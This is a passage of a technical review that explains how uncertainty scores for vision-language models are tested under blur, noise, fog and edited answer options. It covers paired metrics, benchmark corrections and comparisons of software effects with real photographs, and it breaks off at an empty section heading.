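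| Image | blur, noise, darkening or brightening, pixelation, scattered black pixels, black and white speckle, solarization (inverted brightness values) |
| Question | typos, dropped words, shuffled phrases, an invalid rewrite, a subjective rewrite |
| The fit between image and question | an ambiguous rewrite, a question about something out of view, hiding the part of the image that the question is about |

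Seven of the benchmark's nine models answered the altered versions. Each model gave one answer without randomness and ten with it. From these, the researchers computed nine uncertainty scores: five from token probabilities and four from how much the ten answers differed. One of the four, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. For the Gemini models, the researchers could compute only the four scores based on repeated answers.

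### What changed after February

The first version tested four older models. The revision also corrects errors in the CLEVR part. A check against the object lists flagged 138 of the 600 questions, mostly because they could refer to more than one object. The researchers dropped these, leaving 462.

Changing the scoring method changed the results even more. Searching each reply for the reference answer misses "two" when the reference is "2", and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores only 12.7% on the clean counting questions that way. Converting number words to digits raises its score to 98.7%.

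In the first version, blur turned 64.7% of this model's answers about object attributes wrong but only 12.7% of its counting answers. The revised figures are 26.0% and 49.3%, so blur now affects counting more. The old counting figure was probably the maximum possible. If the scoring had accepted only 12.7% of the answers on the unaltered images, blur could not have turned more than that wrong.

The revision also changes which real VizWiz inputs look hardest to detect. In the first version, these were poor-quality images. In the current version, for eight of the nine models, semantic entropy has the most trouble detecting questions that the image doesn't settle.

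### Two measures for pairs

Let *U* be an uncertainty score and Δ*U* its change from the clean image to the altered one. The uncertainty-rise rate (URR) is the share of pairs in which uncertainty rose:

$$\Delta U_i = U_i^{\text{altered}} - U_i^{\text{clean}} \qquad\qquad \text{URR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\Delta U_i > 0\}$$

The hallucination consistency coefficient (HCC) is the correlation between that change and a right-to-wrong change in the answer:

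$$\text{HCC} = \frac{\overline{\Delta U}_1 - \overline{\Delta U}_0}{s}\,\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_0}{n^2}}$$

The subscript 1 marks the *n*₁ pairs whose answer went from right to wrong, and 0 marks the other *n*₀ pairs. Bars denote averages, and *s* is the standard deviation of all the changes in uncertainty. HCC is positive if uncertainty rose more, on average, in the pairs whose answer went from right to wrong.

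In the ten invented pairs below, all the clean answers are right.

| Pair | *U*, clean | *U*, altered | Δ*U* | Altered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 | right |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 | right |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 | right |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | right |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | right |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | right |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 | right |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | wrong |
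| 9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 | wrong |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | wrong |

Uncertainty rose in seven of the ten pairs, so URR is 0.7. The average change is −0.1 for the three answers that failed and +0.2 for the seven that didn't, and *s* is 0.158:

$$\text{HCC} = \frac{-0.1 - 0.2}{0.158}\times\sqrt{\frac{3\times 7}{100}} \approx -0.87$$

The score looks responsive under URR but worse than useless under HCC. But the three wrong answers have the highest uncertainty on the altered images, so a threshold at 0.65 would catch them all. The model was already unsure of those questions before the images were altered, which HCC doesn't capture because it uses only the change in uncertainty.

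Scores A and B, the invented scores from the start, show that neither measure depends much on how far uncertainty rises. Between the clear and the dim photographs, Score A's uncertainty rises from 0.1 to 0.3 on every answer. Its URR is 1, and its HCC is undefined because the increase never varies. Assuming no wrong answer becomes right, Score B's uncertainty rises by 0.1 on the 20 answers that become wrong and stays the same on the other 80. Its URR is 0.2 and its HCC is a perfect 1, even though its confidence falls far too little.

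### The same image twice

Scores based on repeated answers vary by chance. If a model answers the same photograph ten times and then ten times more, the two scores will often differ, and the second will be higher about half the time. Ties lower that share, because URR counts a tie as no rise. If τ is the share of ties, an effect that does nothing gives

$$\text{URR} = \frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

If 10% of pairs are tied, chance alone would give a URR of 0.45, so a URR of 0.5 could reflect a small real rise in uncertainty. With no ties, chance alone would give 0.5, so the same result would not be evidence of a rise.

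The researchers measured this level directly for four models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 4 12B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They split the ten answers to each clean image in half and counted how often the second half had the higher score. This fraction was between 0.45 and 0.48 for each model overall, but ranged from 0.35 to 0.52 on individual question sets.

Five answers give a noisier score than ten, so the researchers also ran the clean images again and compared two sets of ten answers. Either set could stand in for the altered image's answers, so they tried both. Each setting in the table is one kind of alteration for one model on one question set, with URR averaged over three scores. A setting exceeds the reference if its 95% interval lies entirely above the reference's interval.

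| | Image | Question | Fit between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 168 | 120 | 40 |
| Above the five-answer reference | 117 | 61 | 16 |
| Above the ten-answer reference, second run over first | 112 | 61 | 14 |
| Above the ten-answer reference, first run over second | 112 | 62 | 10 |
| Above it both ways | 95 | 51 | 7 |

By the strictest count, uncertainty clearly rose in 57% of the image settings. The other 73 settings aren't necessarily failures, because the researchers set the strength of the alterations by eye, and some may have barely reduced accuracy.

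The next table compares the rises with the share of answers that went from right to wrong on CLEVR. The percentages are averages of the published rates for three models. They exclude Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose output limit cut off many answers.

| Effect | Settings above the five-answer reference, of 18 | Right to wrong, counting | Right to wrong, "is there a ...?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 16 | 36% | 16% |
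| Pixelation | 15 | 23% | 8% |
| Blur | 14 | 44% | 27% |
| Scattered black pixels | 14 | 32% | 11% |
| Speckle | 14 | 35% | 20% |
| Solarization | 6 | 29% | 45% |
| Darkening / brightening | 5 | 12% / 25% | 8% / 19% |

Solarization changed the most "is there a ...?" answers from right to wrong but raised uncertainty in few settings. Pixelation did this to far fewer of these answers but raised uncertainty in more than twice as many settings. Solarization inverts almost every pixel, so a red cube no longer looks red. A model that then says there is no red cube may be describing the altered image correctly and have no reason to be uncertain.

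The scores don't react to every edit, though. The researchers also tried light JPEG compression, a thin crop, a 10% brightness change, new punctuation and a careful paraphrase. Averaged over these edits, URR stayed within 0.02 of the sampling-noise level for all four models, while the benchmark's own image and question alterations raised it by 0.11 to 0.20.

### Where answers fail

For HCC, a setting is one combination of model, score, effect and CLEVR question type. Of 1,902 settings, 693 had a 95% interval above zero and 115 had one below zero. The remaining 1,094 show no clear link between rising uncertainty and failing answers. However, nearly a third of all settings had fewer than ten failures, which is too few to detect a weak link.

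The median HCC was 0.14. Among answers that were right on the clean image, the change in uncertainty ranked those that became wrong above those that stayed right with a median AUROC of 0.60. The uncertainty on the altered image alone did better, at 0.69. The invented pairs suggest that this is because subtracting the clean score removes the uncertainty that was already there. Subtracting also adds the sampling noise of a second measurement. A deployed system would have no clean copy to compare against, so the paired change is useful for studying a score but a poor choice in deployment.

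Some of the results below zero come from a software error in one score, pointwise mutual information. This score compares an answer's probability given the image with its probability given the text alone, but the library took the text-alone probability from a calculation that included the image. On three models, the median HCC was −0.15 with that version and 0.30 with a correct one.

The Gemini 3.8 Flash results show how a technical fault can make a score look good. The output limit had cut off a reply in 775 of the model's 969 right-to-wrong changes, as well as many of the sampled replies used to compute uncertainty. Without the pairs whose altered reply was cut off, the median AUROC of the change in score fell from 0.66 to 0.50, so the score had apparently been detecting unfinished replies.

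### Scores that alter the image themselves

In all these tests, the tester alters an image and checks whether the score changes as it should. Some scoring methods use altered images to compute the score, treating answers that change from copy to copy as a sign of uncertainty.

*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) makes several increasingly blurred copies of the image and pairs each with a rephrased question, using freer rewording for the blurrier copies. A language model then groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other. The score, called semantic entropy, uses the same formula as MedQ-Deg but with groups of answers in place of options. If three of five answers are "cat", one is "fox" and one is "dog", the score is 1.37 with logarithms to base 2. If all five agree, it is 0.

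Zhang and colleagues reason that a nearsighted person who names an object the same way with and without glasses is sure of it. This assumes that blur doesn't change the meaning of the picture. That is plausible for slight blur, but stronger blur can erase small print. If a model's answer then changes, its confidence in its answer to the original image may still have been justified.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, keep the question fixed and add the same mild noise to ten copies. They object to rephrasing because the answers then depend more on the wording than on the image. They also weight disagreements by how far apart the meanings are. After grouping the answers, they pick the most typical answer *p_k* in each group and compute

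$$U = \sum_{k \ne k'} w_k\, w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

where *w_k* is the group's share of the answers and *d* is the distance in meaning. Suppose seven answers are "muffin" and three are "cupcake", at a distance of 0.2. The score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the three were "dog", at a distance of 0.9, it would be 0.38.

The reason to alter the image is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time it sees the original. When Ta and colleagues computed plain semantic entropy from noisy copies of each image, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers rose from 0.70 to 0.76 with Qwen2.5-VL and by about 0.04 with two other models.

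*VLM-UQBench* found no such gain for VL-Uncertainty. When both methods used the same sampling method and number of answers, VL-Uncertainty separated poor VizWiz images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.61 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.65 for semantic entropy on unaltered inputs. The two findings leave open how much the altered copies help. They don't conflict directly, because this test measures how well a method detects poor images, and VL-Uncertainty also rewords the question.

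*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) instead takes a changed answer as a good sign. It hides 80% of the image and measures how much the model's token probabilities change. A large change raises the certainty score, because it suggests that the model was using the picture. Both readings can be right, depending on how strong the alteration is. An answer should stay the same when the image gains slight noise, but it should change when most of the image is hidden. Between those extremes, a changed answer is hard to interpret without knowing how much the alteration lowers accuracy.

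### When the test resembles the score

A confidence score computed from noisy copies of an image measures which answers noise can change. If the test also adds noise to the images to cause errors, it causes them in the same way that the score detects them, so a good result may not carry over to other kinds of image alteration.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions correctly. Adding noise to the images would make 20 of the answers wrong, and adding fog would also make 20 wrong, but only four questions are in both groups. The score is high for the 20 questions affected by noise and low for the other 80, with or without fog.

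| | Wrong answers with a high score | Right answers with a high score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with noise | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 1 |
| Test with fog | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 0.5 |

A tester who used only noise would call the score perfect, although it can't detect any of the harm done by fog.

The advantage should be greatest for mild damage. If the test image has noise of strength σ and the score adds noise of strength 20, as Ta and colleagues do, the copies have a total strength of about

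$$\sigma_{\text{copy}} = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + 20^2}$$

When the image has noise of σ = 20, the copies are at 28, which is clearly worse. If the model is close to failing on the image, it will probably fail on some copies first, so the score gives early warning. At σ = 100, the copies are at 102, only slightly noisier than the image, and the early warning has almost disappeared. Adding noise to a foggy image doesn't thicken the fog, so the copies don't show the model worse fog.

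The same arithmetic applies to Gaussian blur, so *VLM-UQBench* can't show how large this bias is for VL-Uncertainty. Its test images have a blur radius of at least 5 pixels, and VL-Uncertainty adds a blur of at most 1.4, which raises a 5-pixel blur to only about 5.2. Across all image alterations, the median HCC was 0.06 for VL-Uncertainty and 0.05 for semantic entropy with matched sampling.

One result suggests that the bias may be modest. Ta and colleagues also computed their score from copies with blur, color changes, or small rotations and shifts. For Qwen2.5-VL, AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.78 with all four kinds of copy, so different alterations seem to expose many of the same doubtful answers. But the test images were undamaged, so few of the errors were related to noise or blur. They also compared noise strengths on the same collection they used for their main results, which could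 make the chosen setting look slightly better than it is.

A better test would alter the images with effects that the score doesn't itself use. Fog and plain darkening are suitable for testing a noise-based score, but Ferdous's low-light effect is not, because it adds noise. Pixelation and low resolution are poor choices for testing a blur-based score because they remove fine detail, as blur does. The tester should fix the score's settings before seeing any results, and use separate questions to adjust every effect so that it lowers the model's accuracy by the same amount, say 15 points.

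It is still worth including the score's own effect, to measure the bias. Some effects may simply produce errors that are easier to detect, so the tester also needs a plain score based on the same number of answers to the unmodified test image:

$$\text{bias} = \bigl(\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}\bigr)_{\text{copies}} - \bigl(\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}\bigr)_{\text{plain}}$$

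If the copy-based score gets 0.80 with noise and 0.70 with fog, it drops by 0.10. If the plain score gets 0.72 and 0.68, it drops by 0.04, so the bias is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. The copy-based score leads by 0.08 with noise but only 0.02 with fog.

To also compare the fall in confidence with the fall in accuracy, the tester first has to convert these scores into probabilities, as Seifi and colleagues did. The marked answers used for the conversion should come from clean images, because answers from images with the test effect would give the score information about the damage it is supposed to detect.

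## Does the score detect errors or only poor images?

Blur lowers image quality and accuracy together, so a score that reacts only to blur can pass a graded test. Suppose a score measures only sharpness, giving 0.9 to every answer about a sharp photograph and 0.6 to every answer about a blurred one. If blur lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to 60%, this score passes perfectly, just as Score A did by using the accuracy at each brightness level. But on blurred photographs, it would be 30 points too low for easy questions that the blur doesn't affect, such as whether it is day or night. It would also be 30 points too high for harder questions about sharp photographs, where the model gets 60% right.

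Two older medical studies show why it matters whether a score detects errors or only poor images. The model in *DR|GRADUATE* (2019) grades eye photographs for damage from diabetes. Its uncertainty was higher for poor images and tended to rise with blur. The paper counts this in the score's favor because a poor image can hide a lesion, but the higher uncertainty is only right if the grades also became less accurate. In *A Decoupled Uncertainty Model for MRI Segmentation Quality Estimation* (2021), many brain scans that people had judged unusable correctly had low uncertainty, because the flaws lay outside the gray matter that the model was outlining.

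To tell an error signal from a blur detector, a tester needs cases where image quality and accuracy don't change together.

### Replacing the right option

Changing the answer options can lower accuracy without altering the image. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, did this with 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, 210 for each of eight kinds of image, such as MRI scans and X-rays. They tested 12 VLMs and eight uncertainty scores, some based on token probabilities and others on the differences among ten sampled answers.

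Each question had two altered versions. The first added the option "None of the options is correct" and kept the right answer, so the new option was wrong. The second replaced the right answer with that option, which became the correct choice. Adding the option lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 points, and replacing the right answer lowered it by 12.3 to 32.7 points.

The table gives results for five models. Disagreement is the share of sampled answers that differ from the most common one, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

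| | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, option added | Accuracy, right answer replaced | Change in disagreement, option added | Change in disagreement, right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.4% | 40.0% | 14.9% | +5.3 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | 40.7% | 9.5% | +4.0 | −1.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0% | 36.5% | 13.0% | +9.5 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 40.2% | 31.4% | +18.3 | +11.3 |
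| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 36.5% | 30.7% | +22.1 | +0.4 |

In all 12 models, disagreement was higher after the small loss of accuracy than after the large one, which is the wrong order. The number of options probably explains this, because adding an option gives the sampled answers one more way to differ and replacing one does not.

Replacing the right answer lowered average uncertainty in about 40 of the 96 combinations of model and score, and never raised it by more than 12 points. These points aren't directly comparable with accuracy points, because Fazla and colleagues rescaled each score by its range and did not convert it to a probability. AUROC, which doesn't depend on scale, fell in 93 of the 96 combinations.

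The scores still contained some information about errors. For answers that were right on the original question, uncertainty on that question helped predict which would become wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the score based on the chosen option's probability predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80 when the researchers added the option and 0.65 when they replaced the right answer. Since the images never changed, a blur detector could have predicted the errors only if answers about poorer images were also more likely to become wrong.

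On the unmodified questions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 69.3% right for MRI scans and 32.3% for tissue slides, so its confidence should have been much lower on the slides. Image quality may differ between the two kinds of image, but the model was clearly overconfident on the slides, where its ECE was about 0.40.

### Is a missing option a fair test?

If a tester removes the right option and puts nothing in its place, every answer is wrong by construction, but the probabilities of the remaining options still have to add up to 1. Confidence can even rise. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and the tester removes the first, which is right. If the other three keep their proportions, the second option's probability becomes

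$$\frac{0.30}{1 - 0.60} = 0.75$$

Confidence has risen from 0.60 to 0.75 because the format implies that one of the options is right, so a test that counted this increase as overconfidence would be unfair.

Fazla and colleagues avoid the problem by always including a right answer. Their test is still unusual, because the model has to reject every specific option. After the replacement, ten of the 12 models got less than 20% right, while random guessing would have got at least 20%, because no question had more than five options. So these models were avoiding the new option, perhaps because it is rarely right in the questions they learned from. This failure matters for a system whose users may omit the right option. But all these errors have one unusual cause, so the result doesn't show that the scores would miss other errors on clear images.

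A "none of the above" option is harder to justify when the image is missing. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) replaced mammograms with a blank image or an unrelated photograph, or left them out. They asked four models to rate their confidence in each option from 0 to 100. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so a model could give every option a low one. They report that confidence did not fall.

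They counted "none of the above" as the right answer in these conditions. But one task was to choose among four categories of breast density, and every breast belongs to one of them, so "none of the above" is false. An accurate answer would be "cannot tell". In one collection, always choosing the most common category would be right 42.6% of the time. A model that did so without an image should have a confidence of about 0.43 if the tester marks it against the patient's true category, and 0 if "none of the above" is the only right answer.

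Unchanged confidence may also have been partly correct. On the other task, assigning a standard assessment category for suspected cancer, no model did better than always choosing the most common answer, even with the real mammogram, so removing the image may have lowered accuracy only slightly. If so, the problem would be that confidence was already too high with the real image.

Edited photographs are a fairer control because the right answer stays visible. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changes a count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the original images (70%) but only 6 of the edited ones (3%), where it usually gave the familiar number. The edits added no blur and the questions stayed the same, so a score that detects errors should fall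 by 67 points on these pairs, while one that detects only blur should not change.

Zhou and colleagues trained small classifiers to read a count from the model's internal states, though they did not measure confidence. In about half of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly gave the familiar number, a classifier assigned the visible count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer. A confidence score that used those layers might catch errors that the final probabilities miss.

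### Answers that survive blur

The main part of the same study, from June 2026, covers the reverse case, in which the image gets worse but the answer stays the same. Zhou and colleagues asked three models 42,078 questions from 12 collections, using the original images and versions at seven increasing levels of blur. At the strongest level, people can't make out the outlines of objects. An answer counted as unchanged only if it was the same at every level.

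| | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, grayscale | Accuracy, strongest blur | Accuracy, no image | Answers unchanged at every blur level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0% | 61.1% | 37.2% | 34.8% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1% | 63.7% | 34.1% | 37.8% | 28.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 54.7% | 51.8% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 48.1% |

The last column weights each collection equally, while the others weight each question equally. The strongest blur left the models' accuracy close to what it was with no image, yet between 29% and 48% of the answers never changed.

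The contrast was sharpest on RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were right. The accuracy of the other half follows from these figures:

$$\frac{0.927 - 0.5\times 0.933}{0.5} \approx 0.92 \text{ (original)} \qquad\qquad \frac{0.568 - 0.5\times 0.933}{0.5} \approx 0.20 \text{ (strongest blur)}$$

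The two halves were about equally accurate on the original images, so the unchanged answers weren't simply those to easier questions.

A model that answers "no" whenever it can't detect the object would produce nearly the same figures. Suppose 50 of 100 photographs contain the object, and on clear images the model answers correctly for 46 of the 50 with the object and 46 of the 50 without it. It therefore answers "no" 50 times, 46 of them correctly. Under heavy blur it answers "no" to all 100. Half of the answers are unchanged, 92% of those are right, and overall accuracy is 50%. The models that Fauzan and Surya tested in fog answered "no" to nearly everything once the object was no longer visible.

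Zhou and colleagues require the same answer at all seven levels to rule out coincidence, since a model guessing yes or no at random would match the original answer at every level in only one of 128 cases. But a model that habitually answers "no" would easily pass this check. Counting the "no" answers at each level would show how much of the result this habit explains.

### The right confidence when detail is gone

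In this example, the right confidence in a "no" under heavy blur is 0.50, even though 92% of the unchanged answers are right. With only the blurred photograph, nobody can tell which answers would have been the same on a clear one. Confidence should match the chance that the answer is right given what is still visible:

$$c = P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{degraded image, question})$$

A tester who compared confidence on the unchanged answers with their accuracy of 92% would wrongly conclude that a score of 0.50 was far too low.

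If the altered image still shows enough to answer the question, confidence should not change. A blurred beach, for example, can still be recognizable as a beach. If the model has to rely on general knowledge, confidence should fall only to the accuracy of that knowledge, as with the no-image accuracy on MMBench. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked what some cows were eating and answered "hay" at every level of blur, but the right answer was grain. If hay were right for 70% of such pictures, the confidence should be 0.70 once the food becomes unrecognizable.

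Blurring the whole image can't show whether a model uses the part that matters. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* therefore blurs only the region that the question is about. It compares the next-token probabilities before the blur, *p*, with those after it, *q*:

$$\text{VSI} = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over all possible tokens *v*, and a value of 0 means nothing changed. Across six models and three collections, between 40% and 97% of questions had a value below 0.05, which the paper treats as insensitive. Confidence can still change by a real amount within that limit. With only two possible tokens, a fall in confidence from 0.90 to 0.78 gives a value of almost exactly 0.05.

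In a check on 200 questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, the change in the model's output was below 0.05 for 41.5% of questions when the blur covered only the relevant region, compared with 6% when it covered the whole image. The output therefore reacted more often to general blur than to blur over the relevant region alone. A blur detector would behave this way, but whole-image blur also removes more evidence, including surroundings that hint at the answer. A tester could distinguish these explanations by blurring an irrelevant region of the same size as the relevant one.

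Insensitivity to the relevant region doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. On questions about whether an object was present, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% wrong in the least sensitive fifth and none wrong in the most sensitive fifth. On a collection of questions about basic visual details, it got 15% wrong in the least sensitive fifth and 25% wrong in the most sensitive fifth.

### When confidence moves and the answer doesn't

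Bench-C showed that confidence can change while the answer stays the same. Wani and colleagues track this with a margin, the difference in log-probability between the chosen option and the runner-up. With two options, a margin *m* corresponds to a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), so a fall in the margin from 3 to 1 lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.73 without changing the answer. This drop is a fault only if the altered image is as good a guide to the answer as the original.

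Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, made slight image changes designed to shift confidence while keeping every word of the answer the same. They tested seven confidence scores on four models and three question sets. On the original images, the median AUROC across the scores was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. On the changed images it was at most 0.09, so wrong answers almost always had higher confidence than right ones. The researchers also set a confidence threshold that let through 10% of the wrong answers on the original images. In the worst case, 84.8% of the wrong answers rejected at that threshold passed it after the images were changed.

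The answers didn't change, so neither did accuracy. A score that detected either errors or blur should have barely changed, but these scores shifted. However, the researchers caused the shifts deliberately, and for the AUROC results they used their knowledge of which answers were right. Fog and motion blur don't lower confidence only in right answers and raise it only in wrong ones, so the results describe a worst case and don't show how often ordinary image effects cause such shifts.

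### Testing all four combinations

A test that separates the two explanations needs every combination of image quality and accuracy:

- Clear image, accuracy unchanged: ask the same question about the same image again.
- Clear image, accuracy reduced: use edited images like the ostrich pairs, or harder questions about the same photographs.
- Degraded image, accuracy unchanged: use an effect that costs this model almost nothing on these questions, or blur an irrelevant region.
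- Degraded image, accuracy reduced: use the blur or fog of an ordinary graded test.

The tester has to measure accuracy in each case, since even a harmless-looking change like grayscale lowered the models' accuracy by 3 to 4 points in Zhou and colleagues' study. It also helps to choose harder questions and a level of blur that lower accuracy by the same amount, say 30 points.

Real scores may respond partly to errors and partly to blur. If the two responses simply add up, then

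$$\text{fall in confidence} = \alpha D + \beta L$$

where *D* is 1 for a degraded image and 0 for a clear one, and *L* is the loss of accuracy in points. An ideal error signal has α = 0 and β = 1, and a pure blur detector has β = 0. Suppose confidence falls by 12 points when blur costs no accuracy, and by 6 points when harder questions about clear images lower accuracy by 30. Then α is 12 and β is 0.2. Blur that lowers accuracy by 30 points should lower confidence by 12 + 6 = 18. An ordinary graded test would show only the 18 points and make the score look more than half right, when two-thirds of the fall is a reaction to blur.

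A score like Score A, which has one value for each set of questions, could still behave correctly in all four cases, so the tester should also compute AUROC within each combination. In *RiVaT-Fuse* (2026), for example, an uncertainty score detected errors in diagnosing diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the retina, with an AUROC of 0.91. But among the 54 positive cases, its AUROC was 0 because all five wrong answers had lower uncertainty than every right one. Five errors are too few for a firm conclusion.

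The table shows how mean confidence should change in each case, compared with the original images and questions.

| | Accuracy unchanged | Accuracy reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Image clear | Error signal: no change. Blur detector: no change. | Error signal: falls as far as accuracy. Blur detector: no change. |
| Image degraded | Error signal: no change. Blur detector: falls. | Error signal: falls as far as accuracy. Blur detector: falls, possibly by the same amount. |

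## From software effects to real photographs

Software produced nearly all the altered images in the studies so far. Real fog, rain and glare bring other changes, such as a wet road or a shorter camera exposure, and these may affect confidence scores differently. Three studies from 2026 compare software effects with real photographs, though none runs a full graded test on both.

### Matching effects to street photographs

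Tan (2026), in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, set the strength of software effects by comparing them with photographs of real weather. The study is about VLMs that rate streets on qualities such as how safe, wealthy or green they look. Urban researchers use these ratings to track how neighborhoods change, so they need to know how much weather and cameras change the scores.

The matching uses 4,000 street photographs that people had labeled for weather, glare and reflections. For each photograph, Tan computed six statistics: brightness, contrast, color saturation, sharpness, the share of nearly saturated pixels, and a measure of haze called the dark channel. Each real condition has its own pattern across these statistics. In fog, for example, the dark channel was 2.4 standard deviations from its clear-weather average, and color saturation was 38% of its clear-weather level.

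An artificial effect is a good match if it shifts the six statistics as the real condition does. If *z_k* is the shift in statistic *k*, in standard deviations, the mismatch at strength *s* can be written as

$$d(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\bigl(z_k^{\text{artificial}}(s) - z_k^{\text{real}}\bigr)^2}$$

Tan simulated fog with the standard physical model, and the fitted strength was 0.95. A setting of 1.0 is therefore close to real fog, and 2.0 is about twice as strong.

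The rain effect took two attempts. The first version added falling streaks, which made the pictures sharper, but real photographs taken in rain are softer than those taken in clear weather. Tan rebuilt the effect from overcast light, a shiny wet road, haze and drops on the lens.

The artificial glare never matched the real glare. The software adds a bright light source and a veil of scattered light, which make the picture brighter, but the photographs with real glare were darker and had less contrast than the clear-weather ones. Suppose real glare shifts brightness by −0.5 and contrast by −0.4, and the artificial version changes only brightness. The mismatch is 0.64 with no artificial glare, √(0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.89 with a brightness shift of +0.3, and 1.17 with a shift of +0.6. The unaltered photograph is therefore the best match, and the match gets worse as the artificial glare gets stronger.

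This may be because many cameras shorten the exposure when they face the sun, which darkens everything else. But Ferdous's glare effect brightens the whole picture, so the accuracy SmolVLM lost to it may be a poor guide to the loss on photographs taken toward the sun.

The strength of the simulated windscreen reflections could not be fitted to real photographs, because photographs with reflections had the same six statistics as photographs without them. A reflection covers only part of the picture, so averaging over the whole frame hides it.

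Even a close match on six averages is limited evidence. The foggy and clear photographs show different streets, so some of the difference between them may come from the streets rather than the fog. Two pictures with the same averages can also differ in what a model can recognize.

Tan's main experiment suggests that this matters. When a Street View car rephotographed an unchanged street, a VLM's ratings shifted by 0.80 points on a ten-point scale, two-thirds of the average difference between two streets in the same city. About half of the variance came from the scoring, because even recompressing the file or reordering the questions changed the ratings. The other half came from the photographs, but a model built on the six statistics and the capture dates explained at most 7.5% of the variation in any rating.

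The matching does show which strengths are realistic. Of the 57 settings Tan tested, 33 correspond to conditions found in the photographs. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the only shifts larger than the effect of reordering the questions came at the strongest settings, none of which is among those 33. But ratings of how a street looks have no right answers, so the study can't show whether accuracy or confidence would respond the same way.

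### Photographing the same pictures again

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, compared software effects with image damage from real cameras, using pictures that have right answers. They ran 44 image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 200 classes. They also used 18 software-altered versions of each photograph, with nine effects such as fog, blur and noise at severities 2 and 4. Existing collections supplied real photographs of the same pictures, taken from a screen under 54 conditions and from prints under 162. The conditions varied the lighting and the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture.

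The researchers used half of the pictures to classify these conditions by the classifiers' average accuracy as mild (at least 40%), severe (20% to 40%) or extreme (under 20%). They then tested on the other half. Of the 162 print conditions, 86 were extreme.

They asked whether a classifier's responses to the software versions of a picture predict its failure on a real photograph of that picture. For each picture *i* that a classifier got right in the original, they averaged the probability of the right label, *p_{i,c}*, over the 18 software versions:

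$$U_i = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{c=1}^{18} p_{i,c}$$

They compared this average with the classifier's confidence on the original picture. For each measure, AUROC is the chance that a picture the classifier later got wrong had a lower value than one it still got right.

| | Originally right, wrong when photographed again | AUROC, confidence on original | AUROC, average over software versions |
|---|---|---|---|
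| Screen, mild | 16.7% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Screen, severe | 67.5% | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Screen, extreme | 90.8% | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Print, mild | 36.0% | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Print, severe | 65.2% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Print, extreme | 96.4% | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Under mild conditions, the software versions were a good guide to which pictures would fail. Checking the 20% of pictures with the lowest average confidence across those versions found 67% of the failures on screens and 45% on prints. Checking the 20% with the lowest confidence on the original found 58% and 36%. Averaging over 18 gentler changes, such as flips, shifts and small rotations, found only 60% and 37%, so the gain didn't come just from running the classifier more often.

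The information was also specific to each picture. When the researchers swapped the averages among pictures of the same class, AUROC under mild conditions fell to 0.55 for screens and 0.58 for prints.

Under extreme print conditions, neither measure was much better than chance. In about 14% of these cases, all the pictures that a classifier still got right belonged to one class. This would happen if the classifier gave nearly every picture the same label. Whether it got a picture right would then depend on the picture's class, and we can't predict that from software-altered versions of the picture.

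These results concern the order in which pictures fail. They don't show that severity 4 lowers accuracy as much as any particular real condition does. Wei and colleagues describe their severities as nominal.

### Confidence on the new photographs

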